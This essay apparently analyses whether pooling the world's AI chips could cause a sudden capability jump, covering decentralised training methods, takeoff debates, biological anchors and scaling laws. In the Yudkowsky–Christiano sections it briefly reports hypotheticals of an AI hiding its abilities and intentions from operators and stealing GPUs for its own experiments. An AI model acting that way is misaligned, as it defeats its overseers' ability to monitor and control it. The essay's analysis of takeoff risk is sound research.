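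But infrequent exchanges can make training less effective, because the copies of the model diverge. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) derived scaling laws for DiLoCo from small models and tested them at 4 billion and 10 billion parameters. As predicted, DiLoCo did better than ordinary data parallelism at both sizes, with less than a hundredth of the communication. However, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) used the same study's data to calculate that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the compute. If the trend continued, a run over 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute for the same result.

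By that extrapolation, dividing the pool among 23 sites would require about 1.8 times as much compute, a loss equal to less than five months of recent growth in training runs. With 10,000 sites, the sixfold increase in required compute would cancel most of the ninefold increase in available compute that OpenAI could have gained by acquiring everyone else's chips. A pool of a few dozen very large data centres would therefore be much more useful than thousands of small ones with the same total computing power.

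Most large demonstrations of these methods have come from small companies and volunteers who train models over the public internet, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes from training across a large company's own data centres. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1.1 trillion tokens by participants who could join and leave as they liked. Each participant took 30 training steps between exchanges, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in its update, in compressed form, and kept the rest for later rounds. This made each update 146 times smaller. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in an ordinary data centre on nearly twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 70B on several other tests, and the comparison is rough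 because the models' training data differed.

At least two projects have used models with more parameters than Covenant-72B. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reported that DiLoCoX's developers trained a 107-billion-parameter model over slow network links. Cruz claims in *Orion-100B* that a 100-billion-parameter model trained over the internet at about 65 per cent of data-centre speed. This was an early run, however, and TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* reports that it used only 48 A100 chips. At the stated efficiency, those chips would need more than three years to match the total compute used to train Covenant-72B.

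Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and less than one hundred-thousandth of the pooled run. Much of this gap exists because such projects can get so few chips. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that these groups will assemble enough chips this decade. The companies that have the chips can afford better links. The small scale of past projects is therefore only weak evidence that the methods would fail on a large pool, but it also means nobody knows how well they would work there.

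### Failures, mixed chips and trial runs

In ordinary training, every chip waits for the slowest, and one failure can stop the entire run. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 16 million chips would have a failure every two seconds. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulated 2.4 million chips with that failure rate. The cluster spent 18 per cent of its time on useful work if it stopped for each failure, and 40 per cent if it could drop the faulty hardware and continue.

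Google's remedy divides the chips into groups that train separately and send parts of their model to a central program. The program combines the updates from whichever groups are ready, so a failure stops only one group. With 16 groups, the simulated cluster did useful work 86 per cent of the time. The paper's rule of thumb is that a cluster divided into equal groups loses about the same share of its time to failures as one of those groups would on its own. Sixteen million chips in about a hundred groups should then do useful work nearly 88 per cent of the time, the simulated figure for one group of 150,000.

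However, more groups mean more drift between copies. If the penalty for DiLoCo applied here, a hundred groups would need about 2.5 times as much compute for the same result. The paper reports model quality close to that of standard training, but its physical experiments used thousands of chips, and the millions of chips were only simulated.

Separate groups also make it easier to combine different chips, since a fast group no longer has to wait for a slow one. Google DeepMind (2026) says it has mixed two generations of Google's TPUs in one run. Pluralis, a company that develops decentralised training, says it trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips of various kinds. A worldwide pool would be harder to coordinate than either, because it would contain chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei that need different software. Within a group, where chips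 exchange results constantly, the developer would probably still use identical hardware.

A developer would also need smaller trial runs before committing the whole pool to one model for 100 days. DiLoCo has settings that ordinary training lacks, such as how strongly to apply the averaged change. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* notes that researchers can't infer these settings from the scaling laws for data parallelism, so they have to fit new laws to small runs. Problems can still appear late in a full run, as when progress on Covenant-72B began to level off and Lidin and colleagues had to reduce the strength of the shared updates by about a third.

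If the developer ran trials using a thousandth, a hundredth and then a tenth of the full run's computation, each on the entire pool, the trials would take about 11 days at full efficiency. In practice they would take longer, because smaller models and batches are harder to divide among millions of chips, and researchers would need time to study each result and correct mistakes. With the trials and a 100-day main run, the finished model would probably be at least four months away, even if all the chips and links were ready on the first day.

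### Which uses avoid these limits

Slow links between sites and the spread of failures mainly affect a single training run that keeps one model consistent across the entire pool. Some parts of training need less coordination. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and learns from its successes, and machines can generate the attempts with a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. More than 800 machines contributed over the internet to training the 32-billion-parameter model INTELLECT-2, according to Epoch AI, and generating attempts used four times as much compute as updating the model. Sites whose connections are too slow for the rest of the training could generate attempts.

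Separate experiments don't need to exchange data with each other. Each can run within one data centre on one type of chip, and a failure affects only that experiment. The critical batch size and latency still set a minimum duration for each experiment, so beyond a certain point extra chips let researchers run more experiments at once but don't make any of them finish sooner. Separate copies of a finished model have no gradients to share, so the critical batch size doesn't limit them.

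## Arguments that enough compute would produce a sudden jump

In the oldest argument for a sudden jump from spare computing power, an AI arrives later than the chips it could use, so people could run many copies of the finished model. Other arguments rely on a comparison with nuclear reactors, on how far humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees, or on estimates of the compute that human-level AI would need.

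### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is existing computing power that a new AI system could use immediately. The idea grew out of a disagreement over whether hardware or software was holding AI back. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined a prediction by several AI researchers that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060. These researchers reasoned that computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and that software of human ability would probably follow within two more decades.

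In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a post about the talk he and Shulman had given the day before, Sandberg accepted that cheap hardware was coming but doubted that software would follow on schedule. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in machine intelligence. He suspected that AI depended on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to carry out one after another. If so, ten thousand people working for one year probably couldn't match a thousand people working for ten. The overhang argument follows from that suspicion:

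1. Computing power keeps growing while researchers search for the algorithms of human-level AI.
2. The search takes so long that, when it succeeds, the world has far more computing power than one such AI needs.
3. An AI's effective intelligence is proportional to the fast hardware it gets, because it can run more copies, think faster or become more capable.
4. The first human-level AI can therefore become many times more powerful as soon as it exists.

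If hardware is the obstacle instead, the first human-level AI will fill the largest computer its builders can afford, leaving little room for more copies. Sandberg concluded that an early breakthrough would unfold at about the pace of hardware growth, while a late one would be very sharp. He found it hard to make a coherent case for a late but smooth breakthrough.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) called the same possibility a computing overhang in *Intelligence Explosion*. They did not assume that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue, or that faster computers necessarily mean faster thought. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) applied a general formula to the overhang, in which the speed of a system's improvement equals the effort applied to improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. An overhang lowers the resistance because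 existing chips are easy to add.

The second premise, that chips pile up for other purposes while AI researchers are stuck, fits 2026 poorly because companies bought most of today's AI chips to build and run AI. At the end of 2025, a human-level system that filled OpenAI's machines could have spread onto seven to nine times as much hardware. That is an overhang, but a far smaller one than Sandberg had in mind. The third premise is also doubtful on his own evidence, because he found that the link between better hardware and better AI was weak in many fields and that better software produced larger jumps.

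The argument also doesn't apply to a system that is still below human level. It assumes that chips were plentiful for years but AI made little progress until the right algorithm was found.

### Unspent budgets

In *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), Andy Jones applied the idea to unspent money rather than idle machines. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, which had cost perhaps $5 million in compute and another $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft together were spending roughly $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Jones reasoned that a company could fund a model a hundred times larger as soon as its executives saw the commercial value, and he expected such projects within months. He thought existing budgets could support a thousandfold increase.

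Jones listed the physical obstacles himself. GPT-3's hardware came to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres, so a hundredfold increase by several companies at once could have exhausted the supply. Connecting 500,000 chips was also a very different problem from connecting 500. But he was more wrong about executives' willingness to spend than about the engineering. Nine months later he conceded that events had fallen well short of his fears, and that persuading people with large budgets to spend them was much harder than he had thought. GPT-4, released in March 2023, used tens of times as much training compute as GPT-3, which was still less than the hundredfold increase he had expected within months.

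The thousandfold increase eventually came. Jones thought the key question was whether a model of that size would be obviously superior to humans across a wide range of economic activities. If it wasn't, he hoped that progress would slow to the pace of the 2010s. Grok 4 used more than a thousand times GPT-3's training compute and benefited from five years of better algorithms, but no takeoff followed. If ability suddenly leaps at some amount of training compute, that amount is more than Grok 4 used. Companies also have much less money left to redirect to AI than when Jones was writing, because they already spend so much on it.

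### Overhang as a reason to hurry

Some people concerned about the dangers of AI used the overhang to argue for building AI sooner. They reasoned that if the smartest AIs always need nearly all the world's computing hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly release thousands of fast copies, and society has time to adapt. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used this argument in 2023 to justify his company's pace, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence.

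Yudkowsky and Soares reply that intelligence probably has threshold effects. An AI that needs a large share of the world's chips might be just clever enough to discover better algorithms and chip designs. Those improvements could soon support a thousand smarter-than-human AIs that think thousands of times faster than people. They see much room for such gains because a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They add that if the hardware is needed mainly for training, it could run many copies of the AI once training ends.

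Altman's version of the argument fails because keeping every chip busy prevents an overhang only for current algorithms. A new algorithm that is a thousand times more efficient would create a thousandfold overhang even if every chip were already in use. Demand for AI also leads to more chips being built, so starting early doesn't leave less hardware for a later breakthrough. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly point out that Altman himself went on to build far more computing hardware.

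But in one of their examples the sudden gain comes from a discovery, and in the other it comes from machines the developer already controls, so neither depends on pooling compute.

### Critical mass

Yudkowsky has long compared AI with a nuclear pile, and he returned to the comparison when Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated takeoff speeds. The first pile to sustain a chain reaction was a stack of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Each fission, or splitting of a uranium nucleus, releases neutrons that can cause more fissions. If each fission causes *k* others on average, and *k* is below 1, one initial fission leads to a total of

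1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

This gives a total of 10 fissions at *k* = 0.9 and 1,000 at *k* = 0.999. Raising *k* by another 0.002, to 1.001, makes the reaction keep growing instead of dying out. The total then has no limit, and after 10,000 generations the reaction is about 22,000 times as strong as at the start.

Increasing the size of a nuclear pile can be enough to make its chain reaction self-sustaining. Neutrons escape through the surface, and a larger pile has less surface for its volume, so adding more of the same uranium in the same arrangement raises *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes. If AI behaved like this, running the same algorithms on more chips could turn a system that slightly improves itself into one that improves without limit.

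Yudkowsky argued in the debate that gradual changes in a technology can have abrupt effects. An hour before the Chicago pile went critical, it was almost critical, but nobody had got much power out of an almost critical pile. He applied the same reasoning to an AI's behaviour. A system that can hide 95 per cent of the meaning of its actions from its operators has reason to wait until it can hide all of it before acting, so a small gain in skill could change its behaviour completely.

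Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects weaker versions of a technology to come first and to have large effects of their own. Before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, he thinks, someone will build a slightly worse one, and companies will already be using it and investing heavily to improve it. He expects world output to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. If he is right, an AI that could take off when given nine times as much compute would be having enormous effects before it got the extra compute.

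Yudkowsky answers that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology needn't have even 10 per cent of the effect. The Wright brothers' prototypes weren't just slightly slower aeroplanes, and no earlier company with 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, contained little that was new but broke the trend in playing strength. Yudkowsky also expects regulation and slow adoption to keep economic growth near its trend until AI is powerful enough to bypass them, in which case there would be no economic warning of the kind Christiano expects.

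The pile partly supports Christiano. As *k* rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the amplification grows from 10-fold to 1,000-fold, and Fermi's team used such readings to predict when the reaction would sustain itself. Similarly, an AI close to critical mass should already be multiplying the effect of each improvement people make to it. Observers who had seen that multiplication would view a tenfold increase in compute very differently from those who had seen none.

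The comparison with a nuclear pile is weakest on the effect of size, which matters most for pooling. Nobody has identified a loss in AI systems that shrinks as chips are added, the way neutron leakage shrinks as a pile grows. The losses engineers have measured, such as time spent waiting for data and recovering from failures, grow with size.

In one scenario Yudkowsky offered Christiano, extra compute speeds up an AI's progress, but each large gain in ability comes from a new design. The AI first redesigns itself, and its excited developers then give the new version ten times the GPU time, which is close to what OpenAI would have gained from everyone else's chips. The AI then designs something more general, which hides its abilities and steals more GPUs for its own experiments. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that chips alone would cause a sudden jump. In *New report*, which introduces his paper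 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he identifies the central question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much better a mind becomes when it works on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

### From chimpanzee to human

A small increase in brain size seems to have had enormous consequences in human evolution. A human brain is built much like a chimpanzee's but has about three times the volume and three times as many neurons, roughly 86 billion. Yet only humans have built nuclear reactors and travelled to the moon. If the extra neurons explain the difference, modestly enlarging an AI system might also produce a leap in ability.

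Pooling chips could allow a similar increase in model size. Efficient training requires data to grow in proportion to the model, so compute has to grow with the square of the model's size. Nine times the compute would support a model three times as large, the same ratio as between the two brains. A 110-fold increase would support a model about ten times as large.

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds, estimated what this might achieve. Data on people suggest that a brain 10 per cent larger comes with about 5 more IQ points. Davidson extended the pattern, "heroically" in his word, to a brain ten times larger and got about 120 extra points. The same calculation gives about 58 points for a threefold increase. He thought 120 points would be enough to get from an AI that can readily perform 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to one that can perform all of them. If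 this were a good guide, the 110-fold increase would be enough.

The relation between brain size and IQ is probably not a good guide to what more compute would do. IQ tests don't measure anything 120 points above the average, and a relation found within one species may not hold between species and is even less likely to hold for software. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, most of them in a part of the brain that mainly coordinates movement, so the arrangement of neurons matters as well as their number. Language models offer a more direct comparison. OpenAI used about 300 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that covering the same distance in AI would take two more improvements of that size, or about 100,000 times as much compute.

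Yudkowsky draws a different lesson from the comparison with chimpanzees. Natural selection, which adds a few genes at a time, shaped human brains for making handaxes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could also master chemistry, metallurgy and nuclear physics. He concludes that a small improvement in design can make a mind capable in many new fields at once. Even if he is right, the gain came from a change in the brain's design, and pooling computing power doesn't change an AI's design.

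Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for being good at living as chimpanzees, not for engineering ability, so any capacity for technology went undeveloped until it appeared as a by-product of something else. AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so they would probably find and exploit the intermediate stages that evolution skipped.

Yudkowsky calls this an argument from ignorance, because it gives reasons the human case might not apply to AI but doesn't show what curve AI will follow instead. He accepts that general ability should grow somewhat differently when people aim for it directly, and he describes language models as broad but shallow in a way that no animal is. This makes the comparison between chimpanzees and humans a weaker guide to when a jump would come, but the comparison is still evidence that such designs are possible.

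How much weight one example deserves is debatable. Davidson considered an imaginary evolution that selected for speed, produced cheetahs and falcons, and then happened to produce humans, who built rockets. He judged that such evidence would be two or three times as likely if a new technique can suddenly make AI improve far faster. Someone who initially gave that possibility a 10 per cent chance should raise it to between 18 and 25 per cent. But this update concerns a new technique, so it gives little support to the claim that more chips alone would cause a jump.

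Much of the human advantage also came long after brains stopped growing. People with essentially modern brains lived for tens of thousands of years before anyone built a steam engine. In that time, the population grew and people accumulated knowledge by learning from one another.

### How much compute human-level AI might need

If training human-level AI with known algorithms takes a fixed amount of compute, and pooled chips can supply that amount while individual developers can't, then pooling would produce human-level AI in a single step. This argument depends on how large the amount is. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt to estimate it in a 2020 draft report on biological anchors. She treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress, as Epoch AI puts it, and uses facts about living things to guess how much is enough.

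The anchors span about 17 orders of magnitude, from the computation in one human lifetime to that in all of evolution. If the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, thirty years of human life come to about 10^24 FLOP. At the high end, an AI might need as much computation as all the nervous systems in the history of evolution. Cotra assumed about 10^21 ancestors alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm, which gave her a median of about 10^41 FLOP. (*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, gives 10^45, but other accounts of her report give 10^41.)

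Cotra gave most weight to estimates between these extremes. They assume a neural network about as powerful as the brain and differ in how long the network has to run before its performance can be judged. Training takes much less compute if each trial lasts seconds rather than months, since a month is more than 100,000 times as long as ten seconds. Her median was about 3 × 10^34 FLOP for medium-length trials and about 10^38 FLOP for trials lasting years. She also gave a 10 per cent chance that all her anchors were too low.

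All these figures assume 2020 algorithms, so comparing them with today's chips requires adjusting for better algorithms. According to the retrospective, Epoch AI's data imply that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, one FLOP in 2025 achieves as much as about 240 did in 2020. Grok 4's training run would then equal about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms, and the pooled run of 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP would equal about 1.3 × 10^31. Cotra's medium estimate is still more than 2,000 times larger than the pooled run.

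That leaves about 12 orders of magnitude between Grok 4 and the evolution anchor. The 110-fold increase covers two of them and the ninefold increase about one. If the requirement were equally likely to fall in any of those orders of magnitude, the larger increase would have about a one in six chance of reaching it and the smaller about one in twelve. Cotra's estimates aren't spread so evenly, so these odds are only a rough guide. They are also odds of reaching human-level AI, which is the starting point of the claim about pooling, and her anchors include no estimate of the compute superintelligence would need.

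According to the retrospective, most of Cotra's assumptions have held up well, except the one about algorithmic efficiency. She expected it to improve by about 30 per cent a year, but the actual figure was nearer 200 per cent. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold that she and Davidson had expected. At the actual rate, ordinary progress increases effective compute ninefold in about 11 months and 110-fold in about two years. So if the pool could meet a fixed compute requirement, developers would probably meet it within two years without the pool.

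Yudkowsky objected to the whole method, arguing that a new paradigm could make old estimates of the required compute irrelevant, just as no amount of effort would have built an aeroplane in 1900 but builders could do it in 1920. The retrospective, written when its author believed nobody had yet built AGI, finds no such shift so far. It identifies one change in the trend since Cotra wrote, which came in 2024, when the length of tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster. It links this acceleration to models that use more compute to think through each problem, which was a new way of using chips and not just the use of more chips.

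### The gap between partial and full automation

Davidson built on Cotra's framework to estimate the compute gap between 20 per cent and full automation. His best guess of 10,000-fold combines several kinds of evidence that point to very different figures. The table shows how much of the gap, in orders of magnitude, pooling would cover under each estimate.

| Basis for the estimate | Compute needed for full automation, relative to 20 per cent | Covered by a 9-fold increase | Covered by a 110-fold increase |
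|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size, counting compute used in a lifetime of learning | 10-fold | 95% | all |
| Brain size, counting compute to train a larger model | 100-fold | 48% | all |
| Davidson's overall best guess | 10,000-fold | 24% | 51% |
| Improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 100,000-fold | 19% | 41% |
| Top of Davidson's plausible range | 100,000,000-fold | 12% | 26% |

Only the estimates based on brain size make the gap small enough for the pooled compute to cross it entirely. Davidson thinks a gap below 100-fold fits badly with how AI abilities have grown with training compute. Such a low estimate also doesn't account for AI being much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so that quite limited systems may automate a fifth of the work long before the rest. But companies may find it so awkward to automate half a job that they wait until AI can do nearly all of it,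 which would make the gap smaller.

In about a tenth of Davidson's simulations, AI goes from 20 per cent to full automation in less than ten months. He attributes most takeoffs of under a year to two causes. In some, the gap in compute between those two levels is small and developers can still greatly increase the share of the world's chips used in one training run. In others, AI has already automated much of AI research before the takeoff begins.

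Pooling compute raises that share. Davidson estimated in 2023 that developers could raise it by three to four orders of magnitude, and expected the room for increase to shrink to one or two by 2030. Based on chip counts, about two orders of magnitude remained at the end of 2025, and probably fewer by mid-2026, so the conditions for his fastest takeoffs are becoming less likely.

By Davidson's best guess, an instant 110-fold increase would still leave a developer needing about another 90-fold increase. That would take nearly two years at the recent growth rate of effective compute, and much of the growth would come from better algorithms. His model also has ability rising continuously with effective compute. Pooling would move a developer quickly along that curve, but the result would look sudden only if the curve were steep just ahead of the developer's starting point.

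### Where the threshold would have to be

The strict version of the claim, in which the algorithms stay the same, requires a threshold in compute or a range where capability rises so steeply with compute that it amounts to a threshold. Of these arguments, only the biological anchors, the comparison of brain sizes and Davidson's small-gap cases could provide one. These are also the arguments that estimate how large an increase in compute is needed, and increasing it by a factor of nine or 110 would fall short of most of their estimates.

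The nuclear pile analogy, the reply to Altman, and Yudkowsky's reading of the chimpanzee comparison all depend on a threshold in the ability to improve AI. More chips could help a system reach that threshold by letting it run more copies and experiments, but the jump would come from the designs it found. These arguments therefore support the looser version of the claim, if AI research can sustain its own acceleration.

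The compute overhang argument requires a human-level AI that already exists and a reason to think that many more copies of it would amount to a superintelligence. It doesn't require a threshold of either kind, since nine times the chips can run about nine times as many copies.

A compute threshold would appear as a sharp upward bend in the curve of ability against training compute. People who expect such a threshold often point to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as language models grow.

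## What scaling experiments predict from a large increase in compute

As training compute grows, a language model's average error falls along a smooth curve, although some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Formulas fitted to that curve predict that nine times the compute would remove about a third of the error that training can remove, and 110 times the compute would remove about half. It is harder to predict what a model could do with less error, but the best direct estimate is that 110 times the compute would let it complete tasks about eight times as long.

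### The formula and its corrections

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its error, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

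L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third from its limited training data. A and B set the size of these two terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Only the last two terms can fall with more compute, so together they make up the reducible error.

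The formula changed how developers divided compute between model size and training text. Under an influential rule from 2020, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text and scored 67.6 per cent on the MMLU benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0.

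The equal-growth rule has held up better than the constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla.

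Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the original Chinchilla paper could be read in ways that differed by up to 15 per cent. The compute-optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed close to 20 under every reading.

### Nine times and 110 times the compute

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the compute is C = 6 × N × D. For a given C, the loss is lowest when N grows in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these into the formula makes both reducible terms fall at the same rate:

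reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published exponents, the power is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. With nine times the compute, 9^(−0.154), or 71%, of the reducible error remains, and with 110 times the compute, 49% remains. The table compares these results with those from the corrected fit and from a newer fit in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026).

| Fit | α | β | Reducible error left after 9× compute | After 110× compute | Compute needed to halve it |
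|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 91× |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 49× |
| *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.65 | 0.39 | 33× |

The corrections make pooling look somewhat more useful, but all three fits have steeply diminishing returns. Each halving of the reducible error takes 33 to 91 times as much compute. The formula has no threshold, so a sudden jump in ability would have to come from the way ability depends on error.

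Total loss would change very little. With the corrected constants, a run of Grok 4's size that divided its compute optimally would reach a loss of about 1.864, of which only 0.047 is reducible. The pooled run would reach about 1.838. The improvement in ability need not be small, since the reducible part includes everything the model has yet to learn from text. But because that part is so small, forecasts depend heavily on E, the irreducible loss, which researchers can estimate only by extrapolation.

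Small errors in the fit become large errors in predicted compute, because the curve is nearly flat near E. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, applied the standard fitting method to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched the same data at least as well. They extended these fits to 300 times the compute of the largest run in each set. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by between 14-fold and 146-fold. Part of the difference arose because the standard method often misses the best fit, but on artificial data, even two fits within 1 per cent of the best gave estimates that differed 75-fold.

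A developer with private results from much larger runs could narrow that range. Even so, predicting the pooled run would require extrapolating two orders of magnitude beyond Grok 4, and the uncertainty about the effect of the extra compute could be as large as the ninefold increase.

### Whether there is enough text

At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 5.5 × 10^28 FLOP would train a model with 21 trillion parameters on about 430 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated 216 trillion tokens for a run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP, which scales to a similar figure of about 445 trillion at the pool's size. But the best ratio of tokens to parameters for such large runs is uncertain. Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with the data, which would put the requirement between 190 and 610 trillion tokens.

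A developer might choose to use far more training text. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed compute budget, but many developers train smaller models on more text because smaller models are cheaper to run. The batch-size estimates for the pool assumed 2,000 trillion tokens. Training a model of only 4.6 trillion parameters on that much text would use all of the pool's compute.

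Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent range of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The estimate already accounts for discarding poor text and training on the rest several times. So the pooled run would need roughly that whole stock, while a run of Grok 4's size would need about 41 trillion tokens at the same ratio.

A shortage of text would reduce the benefit of pooling but not remove it, because a developer could put the extra compute into a larger model. With the corrected constants, the 110-fold increase would leave 43 per cent of the reducible error if text were unlimited, and 48 per cent if the developer had only 100 trillion tokens. With only the 41 trillion tokens, it would leave 57 per cent, about the same as a 24-fold increase with unlimited text. Even an infinitely large model couldn't get below 46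 per cent on that amount of text. These figures treat every token as equally useful. A hurried developer would probably collect the best text first, so the figures are likely to overstate the benefit of pooling.

Developers already supplement human writing with text generated by models. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on about 36 trillion tokens, including trillions generated by earlier Qwen models. A pool could produce enormous amounts of such text, but this would take chips away from training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, a third of the computation needed to train a model of the same size on that token, and a developer would also have to discard much of the output.

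Good ways of stretching limited text seem to improve models' abilities as well as lower their loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several and found that models with the same loss on text they hadn't seen had about the same abilities, regardless of the method. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past the shortage fairly smoothly by training on data that models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world.

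### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning reduces the need for text, but it needs a reliable way to judge the model's attempts at problems. It also has a differently shaped scaling curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments and found that the success rate on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

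gain = largest possible gain ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ compute)^steepness)

The midpoint is the compute at which the model has made half of the largest possible gain. Suppose a developer is at the midpoint and the steepness is 1. Nine times the compute takes the model from 50 to 90 per cent of the possible gain, and 110 times takes it to 99 per cent. With that model and method, going from nine times to 110 times the compute therefore adds only 9 percentage points. A developer far below the midpoint would gain much more from 110 times the compute than from nine times.

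Khatri and colleagues found that larger models had higher ceilings, and that some changes to the training method raised the ceiling while others only helped the model approach it faster. Pooling compute could therefore help by allowing a larger starting model. A better training method could also help, but it would count as a new algorithm under the strict version of the claim.

The researchers also predicted the later part of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours from its first half. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can be predictable, but they extrapolated only twofold, and the pool could do the whole run in about a minute. The study mainly used mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. The same curve may not hold for work such as planning a company's strategy, where nobody can quickly tell a good attempt from a bad one.

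### How smooth error can produce sudden ability

A model's test score can rise sharply even when its error on each token falls smoothly. Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long and a model has a loss of 0.2 on each token, which means it gives the right token a probability of 82 per cent. If mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right e^(−20 × 0.2) of the time, or 1.8 per cent. If 110 times the compute reduced the loss to 49 per cent of its value, the model would get the whole answer right 14 per cent of the time, almost eight times as often. The average number of wrong tokens would fall only from 3.6 to 1.9.

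Early studies of large language models reported many abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. GPT-3 models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing on the MMLU benchmark, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

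Their best example for the strict claim is Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance. OpenAI's researchers suspected that GPT-3's design caused its failure and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM then succeeded with a design much like GPT-3's. The improvement appeared between a version of PaLM trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and one trained with ten times as much, which is close to the ninefold increase from pooling.

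But the abilities on their list appeared at very different scales, from about 10^20 FLOP for long addition with written working to 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP for Word in Context. Grok 4's training run used 200 times as much compute as the higher figure. A ninefold increase could take a model past several such thresholds, but a general leap in ability would require a great many thresholds to fall within the same narrow range of compute.

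Wei and colleagues also noted that the scale at which an ability appears isn't fixed. Following instructions seemed to need about 10^23 FLOP until other researchers taught it to smaller models. Wei and colleagues also measured loss on six of the tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance.

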